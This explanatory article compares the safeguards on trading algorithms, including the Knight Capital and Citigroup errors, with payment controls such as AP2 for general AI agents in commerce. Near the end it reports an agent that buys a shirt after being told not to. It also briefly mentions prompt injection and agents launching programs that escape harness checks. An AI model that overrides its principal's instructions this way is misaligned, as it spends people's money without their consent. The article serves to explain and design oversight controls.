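# Open-ended action spaces and failures that cross domains in agent commerce

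## What trading algorithms and general agents can do

Agent commerce is buying, selling and contracting in which an AI agent acts for at least one party. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Software has bought and sold for principals for decades, especially on securities exchanges, where a trading algorithm decides when to trade and sends the orders itself. A general agent is a newer kind of software in which a language model runs in a loop with tools and can choose and carry out many kinds of action toward a goal. If a firm told one to keep a warehouse in stock, the agent could look for suppliers, write to them, accept an offer, pay a deposit and update the firm's stock records.

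Those steps differ in action type, a class of actions with the same form and the same kind of effect. Placing an order is one action type; paying and changing code are others. An agent's action repertoire, which machine-learning researchers call its action space, is all the actions it can take. The steps also fall into different domains. A domain is a set of systems with its own records, rules and responsible people, such as payments, contracts, stock or software. In a cross-domain failure, an error made in one domain causes harm in another. Suppose the agent misreads a pack size and orders ten times too much. This purchasing error also causes an oversized deposit to leave the bank account and puts the wrong quantity into the stock records that other people use for planning.

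A trading algorithm can also lose a great deal of money through one error. It differs from a general agent in the kinds of actions it can take, which can be listed in full for an algorithm connected to an exchange.

### Three order messages

Trading firms, brokers and exchanges commonly send each other orders in FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a standard that defines each message field by field. The FIX Global Technical Committee's specification (2023) lists 28 messages for orders and executions. Three handle basic trading, while many of the others serve special cases, such as baskets of shares, or only report what has happened.

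| Message | Effect | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| New order | Submits an order to buy or sell | Instrument, side (buy or sell), quantity, order type, and a price if the order has a limit |
| Cancel/replace | Changes an order that is still open | Identifier of the order, new price or quantity |
| Cancel | Withdraws whatever part of the order has not yet traded | Identifier of the order |

A limit price is the worst price the sender will accept. The broker or exchange replies with execution reports, and while an order is live, the shares traded plus the shares still open must equal the shares ordered. If 400 shares of a 1,000-share order have traded, a cancel message can cancel only the other 600.

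Individual exchanges narrow the form further. Cboe runs several US stock exchanges, and its *New Order Single Message Fields* gives four values for the side (buy, sell and two kinds of short sale) and allows quantities from 1 to 999,999 shares. Under Cboe's *Order Cancel/Replace Request Message Fields*, a firm can change six things about an open order, including price and quantity but not the stock, so an order for one company's shares cannot become an order for another's. Nasdaq's *SUMO FIX Programming Specification for FIX 4.2* (2020) lists four kinds of message that the exchange accepts: orders, cancellations, cancel/replace requests and queries about an order's status. It names FIX's messages for e-mail and settlement instructions among those that Nasdaq does not support.

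Even this short menu yields an enormous number of orders. Counting only plain buys and sells, two sides and 999,999 quantities give almost two million different market orders (orders without a limit price) in a single stock. With a thousand possible limit prices, there are also about two billion limit orders. Because they all offer a trade between money and a stated number of shares, these orders are easy to check. A limit order to buy *q* shares at price *p* can cost at most *p* × *q* before fees. Both numbers are in the message, so a program can multiply them and block the order before it leaves the firm. Pre-trade limits work this way. Like the spending limit on a payment card, they are a single-type control, a check that monitors and limits only one type of action.

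A trading firm's algorithm sends orders. Staff and other systems, with their own permissions and supervisors, do the firm's other work, such as borrowing money, settling trades, hiring people and replacing software.

### How a general agent acts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a three-step loop in which an agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome, then starts again. This loop lets an agent see an attempt fail and try something else, unlike a language model that answers one prompt and stops.

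The language model in a general agent does the planning, but it produces only text or similar output. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that output into actions and turns the results into new input for the model. The harness can also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval. Further software, which Reid and colleagues call the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services.

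A model acts by making tool calls. The developer first tells the model each tool's name, what it does and which inputs it takes. For a payment tool, the inputs might be payee, amount and currency. When the model produces a request in the agreed form, such as one to pay a supplier 400 euros, the harness passes those values to a program that makes the payment. The result, such as a receipt or an error message, is added to the text from which the model produces its next step. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Financial agents use it to read market data and execute trades.

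Outside systems accept these actions because the agent, or the program behind the tool, presents a credential (a password, key or token). One agent may hold credentials for a bank account, an e-mail account and a code repository. Some institutions object to this kind of access. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has forbidden third-party agents to log in to accounts with customers' credentials.

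An agent's tools can cover most of a purchasing department's work, as well as many tasks outside it. Payment tools charge a card or send money from a digital wallet, procurement tools place orders with suppliers, and coding tools read, change and run software. For contracts, Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, under which two agents negotiate terms and produce a cryptographically signed proof of agreement. The payment then stays in escrow until an evaluator has judged the delivery.

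An agent can accept a supplier's offer by e-mail. This makes the e-mail a commitment, an action that binds the principal to a later duty, such as paying for an order in 30 days. No money moves when the e-mail is sent, so a check on payments has nothing to examine until the invoice arrives.

### Long lists and open-ended repertoires

If a firm gave an agent two hundred tools, each with a fixed form, the agent's repertoire would be large but not open-ended. It would be tedious, but someone could work through the whole list, identifying each tool's worst use and setting a limit for it.

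An agent with general tools such as a browser, e-mail or code execution has an open-ended repertoire, meaning that nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. A browser tool needs only a few kinds of action, such as opening an address, clicking and entering text, but the effect of a click depends on the page. A click may start a video, accept a supplier's terms of business or delete a customer database, and the tool call looks nearly the same each time. A code interpreter takes a single input, which can be any program the model writes, and runs it. The effect of an e-mail depends on its reader, who may ship goods because of one sentence.

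The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of what it can do. An agent with only a browser has fewer tools than the 28 messages in the FIX list, but it can do far more kinds of things.

The set of actions open to an agent can also grow without any change to the agent. Mao and colleagues give the example of x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase initiated. When a program requests a paid web resource, the server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. An agent with a funded wallet and suitable software can pay and repeat the request, even if its principal has never had an account with the seller. As more sites adopt the protocol, the agent can spend money in more places.

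Clicks and programs are finite, and each ends as a command to some system, so an administrator can list and filter them. This is a real means of control. For example, a code interpreter with no network connection and no credentials can do little beyond calculation. But a limit has to restrict what commands do, and a list of permitted commands restricts only their form. The same kind of web request can submit a search or a signed order. How open-ended an agent's actions are in practice therefore depends on the connections and credentials behind its tools as much as on the tools.

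A system's connections and credentials also determine its blast radius, the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before someone has to give a new authorization. A faulty trading algorithm may lose a ruinous amount of money, but within the firm the damage begins with unwanted trades. A general agent's blast radius can include payments, promises, altered records and changed software. Repairing a mistake may require a compensating action, a later action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one, such as a refund or an offsetting trade. A trading firm that has bought too many shares can sell them, perhaps at a loss, with the same type of order message it used to buy them. A general agent would need a different remedy for each type of action, and some actions, such as sending an e-mail that the recipient has already read, have no exact remedy.

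### Cases in between

Some real systems fall between programs that only send orders and agents that can do anything. Mao and colleagues distinguish three types: programmatic traders, which follow fixed rules; co-pilot systems, which need a person's confirmation; and autonomous financial agents, which hold accounts or payment credentials and carry out transactions without approval for each one. They also define four levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3, people set only goals and constraints. These levels measure how much people supervise the agent, not how many types of action it can take, so a level 3 agent might only be able to buy and sell shares.

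Language models that trade through retail brokers may read news and weigh arguments in ordinary language, unlike conventional trading algorithms, but they still give the broker a decision to buy, hold or sell. Robinhood, a US broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

A trading agent with a narrow output may still be able to do many other things. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading designs and found that two run model-written programs directly on the host computer, without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch). Those two can in principle do whatever the host's permissions allow. None of the seven releases contained code for executing real orders, so they are evidence of how researchers build such agents but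 only weak evidence about the accounts at Robinhood.

Many customer-facing agents have only a few tools. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that these agents mostly turn documents into structured data or answer queries from a handbook. Firms gave more freedom to internal agents, such as coding assistants, whose output a person or a test can check. Consumers used the agents with the widest range of actions, such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests and don't need a risk department's approval.

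What an agent can do also depends on who supplies it. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that MIT researchers distinguish between agents provided by the platform hosting the transaction and agents that users bring themselves. A platform can restrict its agent to its own shop, whereas a user's agent works across services. The more services it works across, the more credentials it is likely to hold.

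### Agents in commerce in late 2026

The large retail products still require a person to confirm before payment by default. OpenAI's 2025 description of Instant Checkout had the user tap "Buy" inside ChatGPT and confirm the order, shipping and payment details. The feature struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced a partnership for payments by agents. A Visa executive told Global News that customers would have to approve each transaction during the beta stage.

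ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November for a limited group of US subscribers. OpenAI's personal agents search for products, compare them and complete the checkout. Before each purchase, the user reviews the products, amount and card and confirms, for example with a fingerprint (Medianews, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, 2026). OpenAI says users will later be able to set spending limits, product categories or periods within which the agent buys more independently.

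Walmart announced that each agent in a customer's account will have its own profile. By default, the customer will have to approve every purchase, but can choose to set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, up to which the agent may spend without approval. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Amazon, by contrast, has blocked an outside agent, Meta's Muse, from its retail site.

Agent commerce is small but growing fast. Daily spending through the agent wallet of Stripe, a payments company, rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but Inc. Russia notes that Stripe gives no absolute sums and that the spending started from a low base. Of roughly 320 million Uber trips and orders in the last week of October, about 500 came through agents. CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites data from Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, showing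 that agents placed orders at 55 percent of the retailers it examined over the Black Friday period but accounted for well under 1 percent of purchases. A person may have approved any of these orders, so the counts are at best an upper bound on purchases made without confirmation.

Consumers seem reluctant to give up that confirmation. In an Okta survey reported by Digiday, 31 percent said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41 percent said they would not. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6 percent of consumers surveyed would let an agent buy on its own. Differences in question wording probably explain part of the gap between 31 and 6 percent, and neither figure measures what people have done.

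Payments between machines have gone further, though in very small amounts. CoinTurk, citing the data firm Allium, reports that agents made 68.3 million blockchain payments in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. Payments of that size suit single data queries or calls to an online service, which x402 lets agents pay for without a person's authorization. Larger purchases of this kind may follow. Axios reports that OpenAI's Codex coding agents could eventually buy computing capacity and other services within limits the user sets. A single agent would then both change a firm's software and pay for the services that software runs on.

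## How errors by trading algorithms are caught

Suppose a trading firm's algorithm creates an order to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each, for a total of at most $20,000. Before the order becomes a trade, it must pass checks by the firm or its broker and then by the exchange. A few remedies are still available after the trade.

### One order's path through the controls

In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) governs the checks made before an order reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 for brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to a trading venue, and it covers both their own orders and those of customers who trade through them. The SEC release that introduced the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, requires controls to block orders that appear to be mistakes or that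 would exceed a credit or capital limit.

A firm looks for mistakes by comparing each order's price and size with set limits. If a faulty program ordered 1,000,000 shares of a $20 stock instead of 1,000, a firm with a limit of $1 million per order would block the $20 million order. The rule also calls for checks on duplicates and on orders sent within a short period, because an algorithm can repeat a reasonable order until the total is too large.

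The credit or capital check adds orders together. If *E* is the firm's existing exposure and *L* is its limit, a new order to buy *q* shares at price *p* may go out only if *E* + *p* × *q* ≤ *L*. A firm with no existing exposure and a $5 million limit could send 250 of the $20,000 orders but not a 251st. In an example from the SEC, an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but the total reaches $720 million in two minutes.

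The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues they use. To cancel only the faulty orders, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each one came from. The kill function does not reverse completed trades.

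The European Commission also requires firms to have controls at three stages, because different types of risk need different controls. Firms must check orders before they reach a venue, run real-time alerts for disorderly trading and breached limits, and monitor market and credit risk after trades.

If the price of a stock moves sharply, the exchange may pause trading in it. A mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down does this for large US stocks. As Wang and Saxena model it, the price must stay within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC reports that order-entry errors set off an earlier kind of single-stock pause twice in 2010, in shares of the Washington Post Company and of Progress Energy. A pause gives people time to find an error, but an error that barely moves the price will not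 start one.

Exchanges can also cancel clearly erroneous trades. On 4 January 2010, mistaken trades pushed shares of Rambus, a technology company, down by about 35 percent during the day. According to press reports cited by the SEC, exchanges then cancelled a series of trades made about $5 below the day's average price. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to set out a policy for cancelling orders and transactions.

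### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

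The error began with an update to Knight's order router, SMARS, which split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to trading venues. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The flag started the new code on the seven updated servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and never retested the rest. The eighth server therefore kept sending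 child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions (shares it had sold without owning) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, and the 212 parent orders passed those checks. It had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as a comparison with the orders coming in. A limit on the size of single orders would probably have missed the error even after the router, because the executions averaged about 100 shares each. A cap on order prices did not apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

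The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit on its total position. That limit could have stopped the router, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

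Knight's router could only send orders, which limited the kind of damage it could do. Its errors left the firm with shares to sell and short positions to buy back. But this did not limit the size of the loss, because the router repeated a permitted action millions of times. Some of the harm also reached other investors. In 75 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

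Before the incident, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls under the new market access rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

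A trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London-based brokerage, made an error that an algorithm then carried out. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, divided into 349 stock orders.

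The trader checked the size of the sale, but only in one field. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of the index, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, with soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. One of them was a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, but its warning did not show the total because market data was missing. A final box showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

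| Layer | Stopped | Left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 orders, $248bn | 291 orders, $196bn |
| Rejection by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 orders, $7bn | 284 orders, $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163bn | 42 orders, $24.6bn |

The FCA's own figures for the last row do not subtract exactly. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders that the system later suspended. The firm lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

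The hard blocks applied to each stock order separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They stopped the 58 largest orders. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the size of the whole intended sale. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had never installed it in London.

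Another hard block compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume. It covered orders sent straight to the market but not those that went through the firm's trading algorithms, as this basket did. According to the FCA, this block would also have cancelled every order in the basket if it had covered them.

During trading, a further control suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from its starting point. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended eight orders at that threshold. It helped more that the algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error.

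Staff monitoring for such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had found the error on a risk display and cancelled the basket. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

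The PRA also criticised how Citigroup tested its algorithms. The bank had tested each system separately and had not followed a trade through all of them, a test that could have exposed gaps between the controls.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reported a similar weakness in its 2026 findings. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that rely too heavily on several stand-alone control systems and do not consider them together. For example, a customer may send a moderate number of messages through each of several connections, but far too many in total. The findings show that the problem persists, but FINRA does not say how many firms had it.

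### Trading agents built on language models

A broker can apply the same limits to orders from a language model as to those from a conventional algorithm. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 published designs for trading agents, using their FARSIGHT rating framework. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, which takes more than four minutes to decide in one popular design. None of the seven designs with released code enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position once its loss reaches a set level) outside the model. One release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. A broker's checks might still impose these limits if someone connected the code to a real account.

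To estimate the damage the missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena simulated a market in a single stock. In the main test, 400 agents each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The researchers based the agents' probabilities of buying or selling on the answers three commercial language models gave to similar situations. They then released a fake headline about an accounting investigation. Without agents, the price fell by 0.1 percent. With 400 agents and no controls, it fell by more than 9 percent on average, and every run ended in a crash, defined as a fall to at least 5 percent below the stock's true value.

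Hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading after a loss of 3 percent. They reduced the average fall to 3.6 percent, but 6 percent of the runs still crashed because the agents sold on the headline before they had lost anything. An automatic halt, which froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, reduced the average fall to 1.1 percent. No run crashed with both the halt and the hard limits in place. Both controls relied on prices and positions, which a broker can see, and did not require interpreting the news that the models read.

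The simulated exchange pause did not start in any of 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. When the researchers used a loss limit that sold an agent's shares instead of one that stopped the agent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, as each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

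The simulation is good evidence about which control works better in this simulated market, because each control was tested against the same random noise and shocks. It also shows how a crash can arise when many agents follow similar rules. It cannot be used to estimate how likely such a crash is on a real exchange, where agents have different instructions and the true value of a stock is unknown. The results also depend heavily on some assumptions. When the agents' decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 100 to 13 percent with 400 agents, but was still 97 percent with 600 agents.

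### Five conditions and the general agent

The controls on trading rely on five conditions: a closed list of possible messages, a common measure of what an order can cost, a single checkpoint that every order goes through, a cheap way to offset a trade, and one firm responsible for the checkpoint. Some of these conditions hold for some of a general agent's actions.

A firm can write a check for each kind of order when its trading algorithm can send only a closed list of messages, though FINRA found that some firms had excluded certain order types from their price checks. Checking every kind of action is also possible for a general agent that can only reorder listed goods from approved suppliers, but not for one with an open-ended set of actions.

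Trading controls measure orders by price times quantity, so a firm can add up thousands of orders in different stocks and compare the total with one limit. The same method works for a general agent's payments and for its purchases with a stated price. It does not work for deleting a database or promising to buy from only one supplier, because neither action comes with a price that a program could add to the total. Someone could estimate the cost, but only if they knew what the action would do. Citigroup's soft limit shows that even in trading, a measure is useless when the data behind it is missing.

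Under the market access rule, every order has to pass the broker's checks before it reaches a venue. For a general agent, the obvious place for such checks is the harness, which carries out the model's tool calls. But an agent can use one tool call to start a program that then sends thousands of requests by itself. A harness that checks only the call would miss those requests, just as Knight's early checks examined 212 parent orders and missed the millions of child orders that followed. To bring all requests back through a single checkpoint, a firm would have to route the program's connections through a further check. This is possible on the firm's own computers, but harder when the agent works through outside services.

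Trading errors are relatively cheap to reverse. A firm can cancel an open order at little cost, and it can usually offset a completed trade by making the opposite trade at roughly the market price. Citigroup and Knight both lost large sums, but Citigroup's loss was only about 3 percent of the value of the shares it sold by mistake, and Knight's was about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. By contrast, a general agent may need the seller's consent for a refund, and it cannot take back confidential prices that it has sent to a competitor.

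Finally, someone has to be responsible for the gate. The SEC requires the financial controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, and holds the broker legally responsible for all trading under its market identifier. With a general agent, one company may supply the model, another may supply the harness, and a bank may set the payment limits, while each seller runs its own checks. A large firm could take responsibility for its own side by running the harness and holding all the credentials itself. A consumer with a ready-made agent usually has to accept the checks these companies provide, and there may be no company responsible for the whole gate.

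## What payment controls check when an agent buys

Paying is the easiest thing a general agent does in commerce to control with methods like a broker's. A payment has a specific amount and a fixed format, and it has to go through a bank, card network or wallet provider that can refuse it. Payment authorization has become the most developed control on a single type of action in agent commerce. A detailed public example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025.

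Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group. The current specification still has a pre-release version number, 0.2. Its main addition is support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

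### One purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains sample records for a pair of gold sneakers that cost $199. Suppose the user wants an agent to buy them without asking again. The user grants permission through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate approves one particular cart. (Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.)

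The purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. In the sample, the Checkout Mandate allows one pair of these sneakers from one named shop, and the Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the user these conditions. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
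3. The agent fills a cart at the shop. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the item, the price and the terms for delivery and returns.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this checkout. Both contain a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and conditions, and may pass the mandates on to the card network. If everything matches, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
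6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop compares them with the cart and the user's conditions, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates again before the money moves, and both companies return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the agent fills the cart first and the user approves the exact items and price.

The user's signature proves that someone used the trusted surface to approve the conditions. In one variant, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key, and the shop has to trust that the company asked the user. The shop's signature proves that it offered these goods at this price. The agent's signature proves only that software holding the agent's key chose this checkout, which may still have been a poor choice.

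Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the card network can receive the Payment Mandate, which contains the amount, the payee, the payment method and the hash of the checkout. For privacy, the list of goods goes to the shop instead. The network can refuse a payment of $250 or a payment to a different shop, but it cannot tell whether the agent spent the $199 on sneakers or gift cards. The shop has to check that, even though it profits from the sale. If the user disputes the purchase, an investigator can use the hash to match the two sets of records.

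AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every model in the system as a potential attacker and requires conventional code to do the checking. If that code encounters a condition it does not recognise, the check fails. A shop that cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions can ask the user to come back and approve it.

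The protection against using one mandate twice is weaker. The agent must not present a mandate again unless it has a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Wallet providers and card networks may reject overlapping attempts, but AP2 does not require them to. Part of the protection therefore depends on the software around the agent, even though the agent is what the protection is meant to restrain.

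Users can also allow repeated purchases within a budget. If the agent has already spent *S* under a mandate with budget *B*, a new payment of *p* may go ahead only if *S* + *p* ≤ *B*, which is the same kind of sum as a broker's exposure check. Spending is totalled separately for each mandate, so two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each allow the agent to spend $2,000. AP2's rules for single payments define the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example gives it as 100.50. A program that reads this field as cents and one that reads it as dollars would disagree by a factor of 100.

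### Cards, card networks and stablecoins

Card issuers already offer simpler controls, such as declining payments above a spending limit or to shops in a blocked merchant category like gambling. These controls work with any agent that pays by card, and the seller does not have to adopt a new protocol. But a merchant category describes the shop rather than the purchase, so a supermarket's category is the same whether the agent buys vegetables or gift cards.

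The card networks' common rules for agent payments are still a draft framework, which EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has released for comment. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized.

Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant log that links a consumer's identity and instructions to the agent's action. Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Visa uses a simpler control in the beta stage of its partnership with OpenAI and requires the customer to approve each transaction.

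Some agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a blockchain for payments. A seller's server states a price, the agent returns a payment credential, and the server sends a receipt. For repeated small purchases, the agent can put money in escrow and sign a voucher for each use. The server can also tie a payment to a hash of the agent's request, so nobody can reuse the credential for a different request.

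| Control | What it observes | What it can refuse | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spending limit | Amount, and often the total so far | A payment above the limit | When the shop asks the issuer to approve the payment |
| Merchant-category block | The shop's category code | Any payment to a blocked category | When the shop asks the issuer to approve the payment |
| AP2 v0.2 | Goods, shop, amount, payment method and dates, divided between several companies | A purchase outside the conditions the user signed | Before the wallet provider issues a token, and again before the shop takes payment |
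| Visa's beta with OpenAI | The transaction put to the customer | Anything the customer does not approve | Before each payment |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The consumer's identity and instructions, and the agent's action | Nothing by itself, but the shop can use it to decide whether to ask for confirmation | Before the shop completes the purchase |
| MPP | Amount and, optionally, a hash of the request | A payment that does not match the request or exceeds the money in escrow | Before the seller provides the service |

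An agent may encounter different controls at different shops. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) reports on the three companies' efforts to connect their systems. AP2 is optional under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the whole purchase, and applies only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support for it.

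### What happens outside the payment

An agent can cause harm without making a payment, or after making one that passes every check.

If an agent orders goods on credit, a spending limit can block the payment only once the invoice arrives. Blocking it keeps the money in the firm's account but does not cancel the commitment, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods.

Free trials involve a similar delay. An agent may sign up for one at a price of zero, which is within any spending limit. A month later, the seller starts charging the user's card. AP2's recurrence condition limits how often an agent can reuse a mandate, but none of AP2's standard conditions covers the renewal terms the agent accepted. The renewal may look like an ordinary small charge to the card issuer.

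The sneakers could also go to the wrong address. AP2's standard conditions for a checkout cover the shop and the items. Developers can define others, including one for the address, but a check at the time of purchase would still miss a later change. If the agent edited the address in the user's shop account after paying, the sneakers would go to the wrong house even though every payment record was correct.

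AP2 protects some data by keeping card numbers away from the shopping agent and requiring the agent to reveal only the conditions that each company needs to check. But these rules do not cover what the agent writes to a seller while discussing a purchase. If the agent mentioned that the user would pay up to $200, a seller who normally charged $150 could ask for $199, and the payment would still pass AP2's checks.

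An agent that enters the wrong quantity in a stock record makes no payment. Other software or staff may later order goods based on that figure, with each order within its own limit.

### Approval and intent

If the user complains that the agent bought the wrong thing, the mandates can help settle what happened. AP2 describes them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Elsewhere, AP2's documentation makes the stronger claim that the signed mandate proves the user's intent, and presents it as an answer to agents that misread a request. The signature cannot prove intent, because the agent writes the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the specification does not cover how it does so. If the agent misunderstands the request, the mandate will contain the same mistake. A user who approves the text without noticing the mistake still gives it a valid signature, much as Citigroup's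 trader clicked "OK" on a sale that was far too large.

In one example from the documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. AP2's standard conditions can express the number of tickets, the seller and the maximum price, but not "close to the main stage", unless the agent can turn that into a list of acceptable ticket types. A seller that is unsure about such a request can make the user confirm it, but a seller that is sure may go ahead without confirmation even if its idea of "close" differs from the user's.

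In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a simpler failure. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and the retailer cannot know that this task excluded buying.

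AP2 would help here if the payment service required a mandate before releasing money, because the agent would not have one for the shirt. But the agent could still buy the shirt if it could use a card stored in the user's shop account.

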